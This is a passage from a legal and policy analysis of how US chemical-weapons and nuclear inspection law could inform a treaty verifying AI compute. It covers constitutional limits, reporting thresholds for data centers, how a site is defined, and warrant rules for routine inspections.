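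Before the implementing act passed, Yoo suggested that Congress could make inspections depend more on the owner's consent or stop prosecutors from using what inspectors found. The final act moved partway toward the first suggestion. Inspectors cannot force entry themselves, because the State Department must authorise each visit and a judge must approve entry if the company refuses. The Additional Protocol Implementation Act likewise requires the US government to authorise each visit. These rules leave coercion to accountable American officials, which answers most of Yoo's objection, though the OPCW still selects the sites. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

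Roger Pilon, a constitutional scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that if Congress added enough safeguards of this sort to satisfy the Constitution, other countries could add them too, and the inspections would no longer catch anyone. His concern has some merit, but it applies more to surprise inspections than to routine visits, where a warrant adds a delay of a day or two.

The Appointments Clause could cause more trouble for a compute agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (updated in 2026) cites *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) for the current test, under which an officer holds a "continuing" position established by law and exercises significant authority. The Office of Legal Counsel adopted a similar test in 2007 and applied it to any position, "however labeled", so the 1996 answer may be weaker now. An OPCW inspector who visits a plant for a day,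 in a post that US law did not create, still fits the definition of an officer poorly. But MIRI's draft would station inspectors at data centers and require both American and Chinese representatives to approve large training runs in writing. A federal law that gave a Chinese official a veto over an American company's work would be much harder to defend. A safer design would have the foreign inspectors report their findings and leave the decision to a US official.

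It is also unsettled whether an international body can change the rules that bind US companies. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that harm the ozone layer, lets its members jointly decide on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court refused to treat one of these decisions as US law because doing so would raise serious constitutional questions about handing over legislative power. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that courts have no good reason to be stricter with international bodies than with domestic agencies, which receive very broad powers from Congress. Until the Supreme Court settles the matter, a drafter would be wise to assume the stricter view and provide that, if the international body lowers a training threshold, the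 new number binds American companies only after a US agency adopts it by regulation.

### How far the treaty power reaches

Congress can legislate only on subjects the Constitution assigns to it, but a treaty may add to them. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty, although lower courts had struck down a similar law without a treaty behind it. Critics have long worried that a president and two-thirds of the Senate could use treaties to expand federal power almost without limit.

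The issue returned to the Supreme Court in a case under the CWC Implementation Act. Carol Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on the doorknob, car and mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. In 2014 all nine justices voted to overturn her conviction. Six held that Congress had not meant the act to cover an ordinary local assault, so they did not reconsider *Missouri v. Holland*. The other three would have ruled that the treaty power could not support the prosecution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*. The Court did not consider whether Congress's power over interstate commerce could have supported the prosecution.

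Congress could probably use its power over interstate and foreign commerce to require hyperscalers to declare their chips even without a treaty, because they sell computing across state lines and national borders. *Bond v. United States* is more useful as a warning about drafting. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act took its broad definition of a chemical weapon from the treaty, and the Supreme Court refused to apply it literally. If a compute law used an equally broad definition, a judge might exempt a university lab with a few dozen chips, and companies would then have to guess who else was exempt.

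### Why chemical companies wanted the treaty

The chemical industry campaigned for a treaty that would bring inspectors to its own plants. In August 1996, 53 senior executives from firms including Dow, DuPont and Monsanto wrote to senators urging ratification. Their main commercial argument was that staying out would hurt trade, costing hundreds of millions of dollars in sales and putting thousands of jobs at risk in an industry that exported $60 billion of goods a year. The convention restricts members' trade in certain chemicals with non-members, and from 2000 it banned all trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with them. Since the treaty was about to take effect anyway, American firms faced these restrictions unless the United States joined.

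The chemical industry knew what it was agreeing to because it had spent more than 15 years working on the treaty. Companies helped draft the provisions on trade secrets, tried out the reporting forms and let officials run practice inspections at their plants. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that about 2,000 facilities would have to report and that more than 90 percent of them would only need to fill in a two-page form each year. The National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms, raised concerns in 1996 but withdrew them the next year after concluding that its members would probably not have to report.

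Opponents thought the industry cared most about sales. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring (1996) put the direct cost to business at up to $200 million a year and suggested that chemical makers supported the treaty because they hoped to sell more to countries such as Iran. The executives' own letter shows that trade was a motive, but they were mostly trying to keep customers they already had.

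Hyperscalers have no such incentive today. They have little reason to fear being shut out of a compute agreement, because one would be unlikely to take effect without the United States, which has much of the world's AI computing. Negotiators could try to create an incentive by having members refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, or to buy cloud services from them. Withholding chips and equipment could hurt American companies, which depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. But the governments that control those supplies are close US partners and would be reluctant to use them against the United States.

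The chemical weapons ban also required companies to file paperwork and give up some privacy, but it took away no important product, because they did not sell nerve gas. A cap on training runs would restrict what hyperscalers and their largest customers are spending their money on. These companies might accept a register of chips more readily, especially if it replaced a patchwork of state and foreign rules or made chips easier to export. They could help write and test the register's rules, as the chemical industry did for the ban. They seem much less likely to support a cap, unless they come to fear an unrestricted race more.

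### What a president could require without Congress

A president could collect some of the information for a compute agreement under existing law. The strongest authority is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government direct parts of the economy for national defense. To administer the act, the President can demand reports, require companies to keep records and inspect their premises. President Biden relied on it in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which told the Commerce Department to require reports on the most powerful AI models and on very large computing clusters. Developers of the models had to describe their training, security measures and safety test results, and anyone with such a cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

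The order set a temporary reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second for clusters, counting only machines connected by fast links within one data center. The example campus could reach twice that if all four halls were linked, but a single hall would fall short. Whether the operator had to report could therefore have depended on how the halls were cabled.

The Commerce Department began collecting information in early 2024, and that September BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, with revised thresholds. Critics argued that Congress had never meant the Defense Production Act for routine oversight of AI. No court heard the argument, because President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the rule was final. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. The chemical rules, which are based on a statute, have been in force since 1999 under presidents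 of both parties.

Other laws provide only part of the authority needed. Export control law lets BIS attach reporting conditions to licences for exported chips, but this power does not cover chips that stay in the United States. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which already supports the import restrictions under the chemical treaty, deals with foreign threats. Executive Order 14110 used it to seek reports from cloud companies on foreign customers who trained large models, but the Commerce Department had proposed a rule and not finalised it when the order was revoked.

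Even a modest reporting requirement can fail if an agency rushes it. In early 2024, the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. An industry group and a mining company sued, and within weeks the agency agreed to destroy the data it had collected and start again with public comment. Data center operators would have the same procedural rights, with larger legal departments to enforce them.

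A president might be able to share some of this information with another government. The Defense Production Act protects confidential company data unless the president determines that withholding it would be against the interest of national defense. The president could then use an executive agreement, which does not need the Senate's consent, to exchange data center locations and capacities confidentially, as Scher and colleagues suggest for an early stage. But the act gives inspection power only to the US government and does not require companies to admit foreign inspectors. Setting a binding cap on training by executive agreement would also go against the Senate's 1997 declaration that militarily significant arms limits should be submitted to it as treaties.

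## Deciding who must declare and what

Once Congress has given an agency the power to collect declarations, the agency has to specify which companies must file. The threshold has to be low enough to cover the firms the treaty is meant to reach, but not so low that the agency must process large numbers of forms from irrelevant firms. The chemical regime bases its requirements mainly on quantity, and the Additional Protocol mainly on type of activity. A compute law could use both criteria. It would also need to define a site, because whether a campus meets the threshold can depend on how many of its buildings are counted together.

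### Quantities of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) sets its lowest thresholds for the chemicals with the fewest ordinary uses. Schedule 1 covers agents such as sarin, VX and ricin, which have almost no place in industry. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that are close to being weapons but are also used in flame retardants, ballpoint ink and insecticides. Schedule 3 covers bulk chemicals such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. The residual class, unscheduled discrete organic chemicals, includes almost any other identifiable carbon compound, such as acetone.

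| Chemicals | Company declares above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams | 100 grams |
| Schedule 2: BZ | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 2: PFIB and amiton | 100 kilograms | 1 ton |
| Schedule 2: all others | 1 ton | 10 tons |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tons | 200 tons |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tons, or 30 tons if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tons |

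BZ is an agent that causes confusion and hallucinations, PFIB is a poisonous gas that can form when factories make plastics like Teflon, and amiton is a pesticide that proved too toxic for farms. Tons are metric and amounts are per year. The inspection thresholds come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's handbook for inspected plants, and the lower declaration thresholds follow the treaty's Verification Annex. Plants between the two thresholds, such as one that makes 100 tons of a Schedule 3 chemical, file declarations every year but never receive a routine inspection.

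For Schedule 2, the rules count processing and consumption as well as production, so a firm that buys a chemical and uses it up has to file too. A firm must file if it passed the threshold in any of the past three calendar years, entering a zero if it did nothing last year. According to the Commerce Department's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* (2025), this lets the OPCW see trends. It also prevents a company from dropping out of the system by pausing for a year. Companies that handle Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals may have to file again if they expand their plans for the coming year. A company must declare a new Schedule 1 plant 200 days before starting production there. Makers of unscheduled chemicals report only on the past year.

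The CWC Implementation Act exempts substances from reporting if they contain less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical. It also exempts unscheduled chemicals that are accidental byproducts and go straight into the waste. The concentration thresholds spare makers of ordinary consumer products, and they make some sense for a weapons treaty because anyone who wanted the chemical would first have to extract it.

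The act also limits reports to the minimum information the OPCW needs to do its work on time, and agencies must avoid asking for anything that companies already report under another law. Commerce looked for existing reports it could use instead and found none. Environmental reports covered chemical makers but left out firms that only processed or consumed the chemicals, and they arrived too late for the treaty's deadlines. Companies must keep the records behind a declaration for five years. Commerce expects even the largest companies to file fewer than 75 pages a year.

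A company that only imports or exports scheduled chemicals files a "report" instead of a declaration, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)*. The government sends the OPCW only a national total that includes the company's figures, and the company is not subject to routine inspection. A compute law could treat chip distributors the same way. Their sales records would help the government check operators' declarations without exposing each distributor's customer list to an international body.

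### Nuclear activities

The Additional Protocol asks mostly what a company does. A firm that makes centrifuge rotor tubes has to report whether it makes ten or ten thousand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement 0694-0135* (2023) lists the forms, which run from AP-1 to AP-17 for ordinary locations. Each kind of activity has its own form:

- Research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material goes on form AP-3 if the US government funds or directs it, and on AP-4 if it does not.
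- Makers of listed equipment and materials, such as zirconium tubes and reactor control rods, use AP-5.
- Uranium mines use AP-6, and the plants that concentrate the ore use AP-7.
- Holders and traders of "impure" uranium and thorium, meaning material not yet refined enough for fuel, use AP-8 and AP-9.
- Exporters of specified equipment use AP-13. Importers use AP-14, but only if the IAEA asks about a shipment.

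A second set of forms, AP-A to AP-Q, is for sites of nuclear facilities that the IAEA has selected for safeguards. The forms require a map and a description of every building on the site, including those that contain no nuclear material.

Most reports are annual, but export reports are due within 15 days of the end of each quarter. A company with nothing new to report can file a one-page "no changes" form. The forms require little detail. A manufacturer gives its name, location, capacity, output for the year and a short description of its operations. A research group gives its location and a general description of the work, but does not have to report its results. Mines have to report even after they close permanently, so Commerce could not rely on the surveys that the Energy Department and the mine safety agency already ran.

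The research forms are the closest thing in either regime to a declaration about AI development. They suggest that a law could require a developer to disclose where it trains large models and, in general terms, why, without revealing its methods. But the protocol covers private research only if it concerns uranium enrichment or the reprocessing of spent fuel or certain kinds of waste, and governments need only make a reasonable effort to collect the information. A treaty that depended on knowing about private AI research would need to impose a stricter duty to collect it.

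### How many companies file

Commerce's 2025 filing on the chemical forms covers 654 declarations, reports, amendments and notifications. The filing gives a total of 675 because it also includes 21 inspections. About three quarters of the documents, 498, were for unscheduled chemicals. Companies filed another 86 for Schedule 3, 64 for Schedule 2 and 6 for Schedule 1. The Schedule 1 documents all concerned trade, since no private plant in the United States makes more than 100 grams a year of those chemicals.

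These numbers are well below the industry trade association's estimate that about 2,000 facilities would report. But most of the paperwork is short, as the industry had predicted, and 129 of the filings were certificates that nothing had changed.

The nuclear figures are smaller still. For 2022, 63 locations and 11 sites filed under the Additional Protocol, which took them 920 hours in total, against 3,698 hours for the chemical forms. Their filings included 16 forms for mines, 20 for concentration plants, 17 for manufacturing, 42 for research with government involvement and one for research without it. The 11 sites also filed 74 building forms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice for the same set of forms, *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – International Atomic Energy Agency Safeguards*, gives 549 respondents but the same 920 hours. The notice does not explain the difference, and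 the lower figure is more believable because it comes with a count of each form.

The single form on private research could mean that hardly any American company does such work alone, or that some companies do not realise they should report it. An agency has no easy way to tell which, since research without nuclear material leaves few traces. Data centers are easier to detect because their chip and power suppliers keep their own records.

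### Choosing a threshold for compute

A compute law could count chips, electricity or operations per second. Chips are the easiest for a company to count, but a newer chip may do several times the work of an older one, so proposals usually convert chip counts into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. That amounts to counting operations per second, since an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second.

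Scher and colleagues would have governments require reports from every cluster larger than 16 H100s, far below the size of around 10,000 at which they expect intelligence services to start finding clusters without help. The limits in their draft help explain the low threshold. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, the size at which the draft bans new training runs, but only a week to perform 10^22, the size at which a run needs approval.

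A drafter can use the same arithmetic to choose a threshold. If operators update their declarations every 90 days and the agreement caps training runs at 10^24 operations, the register should include any cluster that could reach the cap between two updates. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^17 operations per second, or roughly 130 H100s. For a cap of 10^26, it is about 13,000 H100s. Chips run well below full speed in real training, so the thresholds could be somewhat higher.

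An operator could defeat a threshold of this kind by training one model across several small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of sites with 5,000 chips each and warns that monitors may have to watch even fairly small data centers. It favors tracking chips from the factory onward over looking for secret buildings. A chip register would still need a minimum size, but setting it slightly too high would do less harm if the government also knew where every large shipment went.

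Electricity use is a poor measure of AI computing, although it is the easiest measure for outsiders to check because utilities meter it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of data centers above 5 megawatts in the hundreds or thousands, and estimates that more than 80 percent of data center power goes to things other than AI. A law based on power alone would therefore mostly collect declarations from facilities that don't do AI work, such as those run by web hosts and banks. A fixed threshold, such as 100 megawatts, would also correspond to more training each year as chips became more efficient.

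Governments already use power thresholds for other purposes. The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to publish information about their energy use. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) speeds up permits for projects that add more than 100 megawatts of load for AI. Companies have a reason to claim they exceed the 100-megawatt threshold, but they would prefer to fall below a threshold that triggered a reporting duty.

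### The rule BIS proposed in 2024

The United States has once come close to a permanent rule on declaring compute, when BIS proposed quarterly reports in September 2024. The proposal lapsed with President Biden's executive order on AI. It covered using more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large computing cluster (Federal Register, 2024). A cluster was large if its theoretical maximum for AI training exceeded 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s.

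The executive order had counted only machines that were in a single data center and connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second. BIS dropped the single-data-center condition and raised the speed to 300 gigabits. It kept the phrase "transitively connected", which means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even if A and C have no direct link. Under this definition, machines in two buildings form one cluster if a fast enough cable connects the buildings. It is unclear whether the definition would also have covered machines connected by a cable between two cities, because the text refers to "data center networking" without defining the term.

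Companies would have notified BIS by email on the 15th of January, April, July and October, with each notice covering anything they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete response and 7 days to answer follow-ups. A company that fell below the thresholds would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters before it could stop reporting. This resembles the three-year look-back for Schedule 2 chemicals, and it would have kept a company from dropping out of the record as soon as it sold or moved its chips.

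BIS's proposed rule covered clusters in much less detail than models. Its questions were to be about training, model weights, safety tests and security. The executive order required companies to give a cluster's location and total computing power, but the proposed rule did not turn that requirement into a form. The rule counted one multiply-and-add step as two operations but did not specify the precision of the numbers. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and developers use both in training, so two companies with identical clusters could have calculated different totals.

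BIS expected the two thresholds to cover between zero and 15 companies, and compliance to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. The whole American chemical industry has far more filers but spends less time on its declarations.

Most of the AI reporting rules adopted since 2024 apply to models. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model's training passes 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which applies from 10^26 operations, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law requires an inventory of chips. The Commerce Department drafted an export rule that would have based approvals partly on how much computing power the foreign buyer wanted, but withdrew it, PYMNTS reported. For a treaty, model rules are useful mainly as a cross-check. If a developer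 reports a run of 10^26 operations, some operator should have declared a cluster big enough to perform it.

### Where one site ends

The example campus has four halls with 50,000 accelerators each. Whether its operator must file depends on the threshold and, for higher thresholds, on whether the rule counts the halls together.

| Threshold | One hall | Whole campus |
|---|---|---|
| More than 16 H100s (Scher and colleagues) | 50,000 chips: files | 200,000 chips: files |
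| 500 kilowatts (EU energy directive) | About 75 megawatts: files | 300 megawatts: files |
| More than 100 megawatts for AI (White House order on permits) | About 75 megawatts: below | 300 megawatts: above |
| More than 10^20 operations per second (BIS proposal) | 5 × 10^19: below | 2 × 10^20: files |

The definition of a site makes no difference to whether a company must file at a low threshold, but it is decisive at 10^20. A company that wanted to avoid filing could then try to have its halls treated as four sites.

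The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has dealt with similar questions at chemical complexes for over 20 years. The regulations define a plant site as one or more plants in the same place under one operational control, together with shared facilities such as utilities and warehouses. The BIS bulletin for companies, *"Plant" & "Plant Site" Delineation* (2006), explains how to find the boundary. The company starts with the equipment that does the declared work and identifies the building around it. It then goes up the organisation chart to the level that controls the budget and production planning, which may be a whole business group. Finally, it includes every other plant in that location under the same control, whether or not those plants do anything declarable.

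A plant site's boundary need not follow the fence around a complex. A business that is only a tenant in the complex, or that supplies its neighbours under contract, counts as a separate site. So does a plant across town, even if the same company owns it. In the bulletin, BIS warns companies against drawing sites too narrowly. It says that dividing a complex with four business groups into 20 plant sites would be hard to justify, and that each of the 20 could then receive its own inspection.

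At a data center, a hall is the natural equivalent of a plant. In the example, an AI developer leases two halls and the operator runs the other two for cloud and government customers. The developer decides what runs in its halls, plans the work and pays for it, and its only tie to the operator is a contract. Applied literally, the BIS test would therefore put the developer in control of the leased halls and split the campus into two sites, each with 100,000 accelerators and a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The proposed rule covered only clusters above 10^20, so no one would have had to file for the campus, even though its total capacity is twice that threshold.

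Counting linked machines might not have helped. The developer would connect its two halls to each other to train a large model, but it has little need for a fast link to the operator's halls. The operator may also want to keep its customers' traffic separate.

The chemical rules use operational control to decide both how much activity counts toward the threshold and who files the declaration. A compute law could separate these decisions. Its threshold could count all the AI chips on a campus that share a power connection or a fast network, whoever controls them. The chemical rules do something similar for unscheduled chemicals, counting production from all the plants on a site toward the 200 tons. Operational control would then decide only who files for which hall. The campus would meet the threshold, and both companies would have to report.

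Splitting the declaration between the operator and the developer would work better than assigning it all to one of them. In a leased hall, the operator usually buys the chips, installs them and replaces the broken ones, so it should declare the inventory. The developer should declare its training runs, because the operator may not know what they are. If the developer owned the servers and rented only space and power, it would file both parts. In a public cloud hall, the operator has control because it divides the machines among thousands of customers. It would declare the whole hall, and a customer would file only if its use passed a threshold for training runs.

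The proposed BIS rule was less clear about who would have to declare. It put the duty on whoever came into "possession" of a cluster but did not define the word, and a landlord and a tenant could both reasonably be said to possess the same machines.

### What the form would ask for

The two existing regimes suggest a modest declaration form. The operator would give the campus's address, its chips by type and number, the speed of the links between them, its power capacity, and any chips it expected to install or remove before the next filing. The developer would list its past and planned runs above the reporting size, with the number of operations and a general description of each. A site with no changes would only certify that nothing had changed. Before the chemical rules began, BIS tested its forms with nine companies, then rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and flow charts.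 The same trial at a few data centers would quickly show whether companies counted operations in the same way.

Copying the chemical rules' exemption by concentration would do harm, because it would exempt data centers where AI chips are a small share of the machines. Scher and colleagues note that operators often put AI chips and ordinary servers in the same building. On a campus with 190,000 ordinary servers and 10,000 H100s, AI chips would make up 5 percent of the machines, yet they could perform 10^24 operations in a little over a day. The other machines would not make those chips harder to use, so any exemption should depend on the absolute number of AI chips.

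The five-year record rule carries over more easily. If the example campus logged one 16-byte entry for every chip every minute, five years of entries would take about 8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Entries that short could show how busy each chip was and which customer was using it, without containing any code or data. The operator would still have to protect the log, because a rival could learn a lot from two years of chip use.

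### How many American sites a law would cover

Nobody appears to have published a count of the US sites that a compute declaration would cover, but Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide gives a rough ceiling. If every chip were an H100 and every site held exactly 100,000, about 200 sites worldwide would meet the 10^20 threshold. The real number must be much lower, because some sites are far larger and many chips are in smaller ones. Epoch has located large sites holding about 3 million chips, enough for at most 30 sites of threshold size. Allowing for sites Epoch has missed and for those outside the United States, between ten and a hundred American sites seems likely, held by perhaps one or two dozen companies.

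A threshold of 10,000 H100s raises the worldwide ceiling to about 2,000 sites. Several hundred of these might be in the United States, about as many as the filings BIS already handles under the chemical treaty. Below that threshold, the ceiling is no longer informative. At 130 H100s the law would cover universities, hospitals, banks and start-ups, and at 16 it would cover any office with three full servers of eight chips each. The total could run to many thousands, and most of these owners would never have dealt with BIS. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find them through distributors' sales records and interviews with technicians who build data centers. A less burdensome approach, based on the chemical regime, would ask small owners for a one-page annual form and reserve the detailed declaration and routine inspections for sites above a much higher threshold.

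## Routine inspections: selection, notice, consent and warrants

Most companies that file declarations are not inspected in a given year, but every site above the inspection threshold has to be ready for an inspection. Congress designed the process, from choosing a site to entering it, to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. The amendment would also govern a compute law, but how it applies to data centers is much less settled.

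### How the OPCW picks a site

The OPCW may carry out at most 20 routine inspections a year at American plants that make Schedule 3 or unscheduled organic chemicals, and no more than two at any one plant. Companies file about 500 documents a year for unscheduled chemicals alone, so a typical plant could easily go 20 years without a visit.

The U.S. Code requires random selection of these plants, for example by computer. The selection is weighted by the even geographical spread of inspections and by what the OPCW knows about each site, including its chemicals, equipment and work.

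Selection is more deliberate for plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* describes in detail the information about risk that inspectors collect during the first visit, including how toxic the chemicals are, how much the plant stores and can produce, and how easily its owner could convert it to make weapons. The OPCW then decides how often to return, up to twice a year.

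Random selection makes cheating risky because no plant can be sure of avoiding inspection. It also helps the government defend an inspection in court, since no official has singled out the company.

### Six hours to notify, four hours to answer

For Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals, the OPCW must notify the State Department at least 120 hours before its inspectors reach the site. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the minimum is 48 hours. The State Department must then send written notice to the owner and the operator within six hours, or as soon as possible afterwards. The notice gives the type of inspection, the reason for choosing the site, the dates, and the inspectors' names and titles. If officials can't reach anyone, they may post the notice at the plant.

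BIS sends its own notice to the contact person on the company's declaration and gives the company four hours to consent. If the company doesn't consent in that time, BIS seeks a warrant. The government should therefore know the company's position about ten hours after hearing from the OPCW. That leaves roughly 110 hours to get a warrant before inspectors arrive at a Schedule 3 plant, but only 38 at a Schedule 2 plant.

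By law, an FBI agent must accompany the inspectors, but environmental and workplace safety officials may not, a restriction that also applies to nuclear visits. Under the convention, the United States can object to individual inspectors. The U.S. Code requires the President to give great weight to a reasonable belief that an inspector would endanger national security or the country's "economic well-being", and no court can review the objection. A compute law would probably need a similar rule because many AI engineers have worked for a competitor.

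### Consent, and the right to refuse it

The owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge may give or withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". Whoever consents must have authority to decide for the site.

Consent gives inspectors the same access as a warrant would. Under the BIS rules, they may see any area, item or record they need to check the declaration, and may interview staff. These records go back to the start of the previous calendar year. The company may not show inspectors technical data that falls under US arms export controls unless the government authorises it.

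Some sites have a facility agreement between the US government and the OPCW that sets out how inspections there will run. Companies may comment on the draft and observe the negotiations as far as practicable. Even with an agreement in place, they can refuse a particular inspection.

The statute also makes it an offence to willfully refuse entry, or to delay or impede an inspection. The offence covers only an inspection "authorized by this chapter", and if the company withholds consent, the chapter authorises a routine inspection only after a judge issues a warrant. A manager can therefore lawfully turn down the BIS request, but would break the law by locking the gate against inspectors with a warrant, or by consenting and then hiding the production records.

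The Additional Protocol Implementation Act contains the same right and offence, and they can be read the same way, except where the government may enter with neither consent nor a warrant.

### What the judge must see

A warrant hearing normally involves only the government and the judge. The government submits an affidavit (a sworn written statement), and the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant if the affidavit covers every point in the statute. The U.S. Code has a separate list of required points for nuclear locations.

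| Point | Chemical plants (22 U.S.C. 6725) | Nuclear locations (22 U.S.C. 8123) |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The convention is in force for the United States | The protocol is in force |
| Site | It must report data and is open to routine inspection | It is open to complementary access |
| Purpose | To check that activities match the declaration, with further aims for Schedules 1 and 2 | A purpose and a request that fit Article 4 of the protocol |
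| Search | The items, documents and areas to search and seize | The same |
| Choice of site | The OPCW followed the convention's procedures, including random selection for Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals | Either probable cause to believe that a required report is wrong or incomplete and that the location holds evidence of this, or a reasonable general plan based on specific neutral criteria |
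| Earlier visits | For Schedules 2 and 3 and unscheduled chemicals, at most one routine inspection of the site so far that year. For the last two groups, the visit keeps the national total within 20 | No limit |
| Timing | Earliest start and latest finish | Earliest start, expected length and times of day |
| Limits | No longer than the convention allows, unless the company agrees | Inspectors will see and collect only what Article 6 of the protocol permits |

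The warrant repeats these points and names the inspectors and the US officials accompanying them, although a warrant for a chemical plant need only include the names the government knows.

The two lists differ most on the choice of site. The IAEA does not pick sites at random, and it may want to visit a location because a company's report conflicts with other information. Congress therefore let the government justify a nuclear visit with either specific evidence or a neutral plan.

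### The Supreme Court on business inspections

The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause for a warrant, and the government would have no evidence against a plant that a computer picked at random. The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in 1967 in two cases about city inspectors.

In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a San Francisco man lived in a ground-floor space that the building's manager said was not approved as a home. He refused three times to let housing inspectors in without a warrant, and the city charged him. The Court held that the city could not punish him for refusing, but that a warrant for this kind of inspection does not require evidence about a particular home. The city could instead rely on reasonable standards for inspecting an area, such as the age of the buildings or the time since the last inspection. *See v. City of Seattle*, decided the same day, extended the warrant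 requirement to commercial buildings.

*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) concerned an Idaho plumbing and electrical business that turned away a workplace safety inspector. The Court again required a warrant, and said an agency could get one by showing that it chose the business under a general plan drawn from neutral sources, such as the distribution of employees across industries and the desired frequency of inspections. The OPCW's weighted lottery fits that description well, and Congress used very similar words in the Additional Protocol Implementation Act.

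The Court has also allowed warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated industries, reasoning that people who enter them expect government oversight. *New York v. Burger* (1987), about a Brooklyn junkyard where police found stolen vehicles, set three requirements. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The law must also provide an adequate substitute for a warrant, by giving owners notice that they are subject to inspection and limiting the time, place and scope of inspections.

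This exception is now narrower. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a city requirement that hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because it punished hotels for refusing without first giving them a chance to have a neutral official review the demand. The city had argued that hotels were closely regulated. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in the majority opinion that, unlike the industries the Court had recognised as closely regulated (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards), hotels did not pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015).

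The ruling does not require much of the government. As Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* explains, police would have needed only an administrative subpoena, and only if the hotel objected. They could also seize a register in the meantime if they reasonably suspected that someone would tamper with it. But the decision was five to four, and three of the dissenters would have treated hotels as closely regulated.

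### The argument over chemical inspections

Before Congress passed the CWC Implementation Act, lawyers disagreed about whether the Fourth Amendment applied to OPCW inspectors. One argued in 1991 that it did not, just as it does not apply to a search by a private person. Stockton (1992), in *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution*, a study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, argued that it did, because inspectors could enter only if US law authorised it and US officials would have to force reluctant owners to comply. The government acted on the assumption that the amendment applied.

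The Justice Department defended the treaty in *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), Senate testimony by Richard Shiffrin, a deputy assistant attorney general. Shiffrin expected most companies to consent to inspections, since the industry supported the treaty. If a company refused, he said, the OPCW's neutral selection would meet the *Camara* and *Barlow's* standard for a warrant. He added that chemical makers already had little expectation of privacy because of laws on clean air, clean water, waste and toxic substances, and that a company that filed a declaration would know inspectors might come.

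In testimony published by the Federalist Society as *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997), Yoo attacked the government's first bill, from 1996, which made warrants optional. He objected that the OPCW could choose sites without following legally enforceable criteria or explaining its choices, and that no American official would have to check those choices. His main remedy was to require a warrant from a judge who was free to refuse it. He also wanted Americans to handle the objects and documents and conduct the interviews while OPCW inspectors watched and advised.

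Pilon objected to the law Shiffrin relied on, calling the exception for heavily regulated industries "pernicious to the core" because it lets Congress escape the Fourth Amendment by regulating an industry heavily enough. In Pilon's view, a search is reasonable only if it rests on particular facts judged by someone with no stake in the result, so advance notice and objective criteria are not enough.

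Several supporters of the treaty wanted to bar courts from blocking inspections and let companies sue for money afterwards, as Stockton's study proposed. Pilon compared this to restricting someone's speech and then paying compensation. Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, argued that a similar ban in a 1997 bill was unconstitutional. Their article mostly concerns inspections of businesses with no link to chemical weapons, and a footnote leaves aside regulation of the chemical industry, so their criticism doesn't undermine the rules for declared plants.

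The final act met several of these objections. It requires a warrant whenever a company refuses a routine inspection, as Clinton (1997) had promised 18 months earlier in *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention*. It also requires the government to swear to the selection criteria, and the judge receives the OPCW's reasons for choosing the site. Its inspection and warrant provisions do not ban injunctions.

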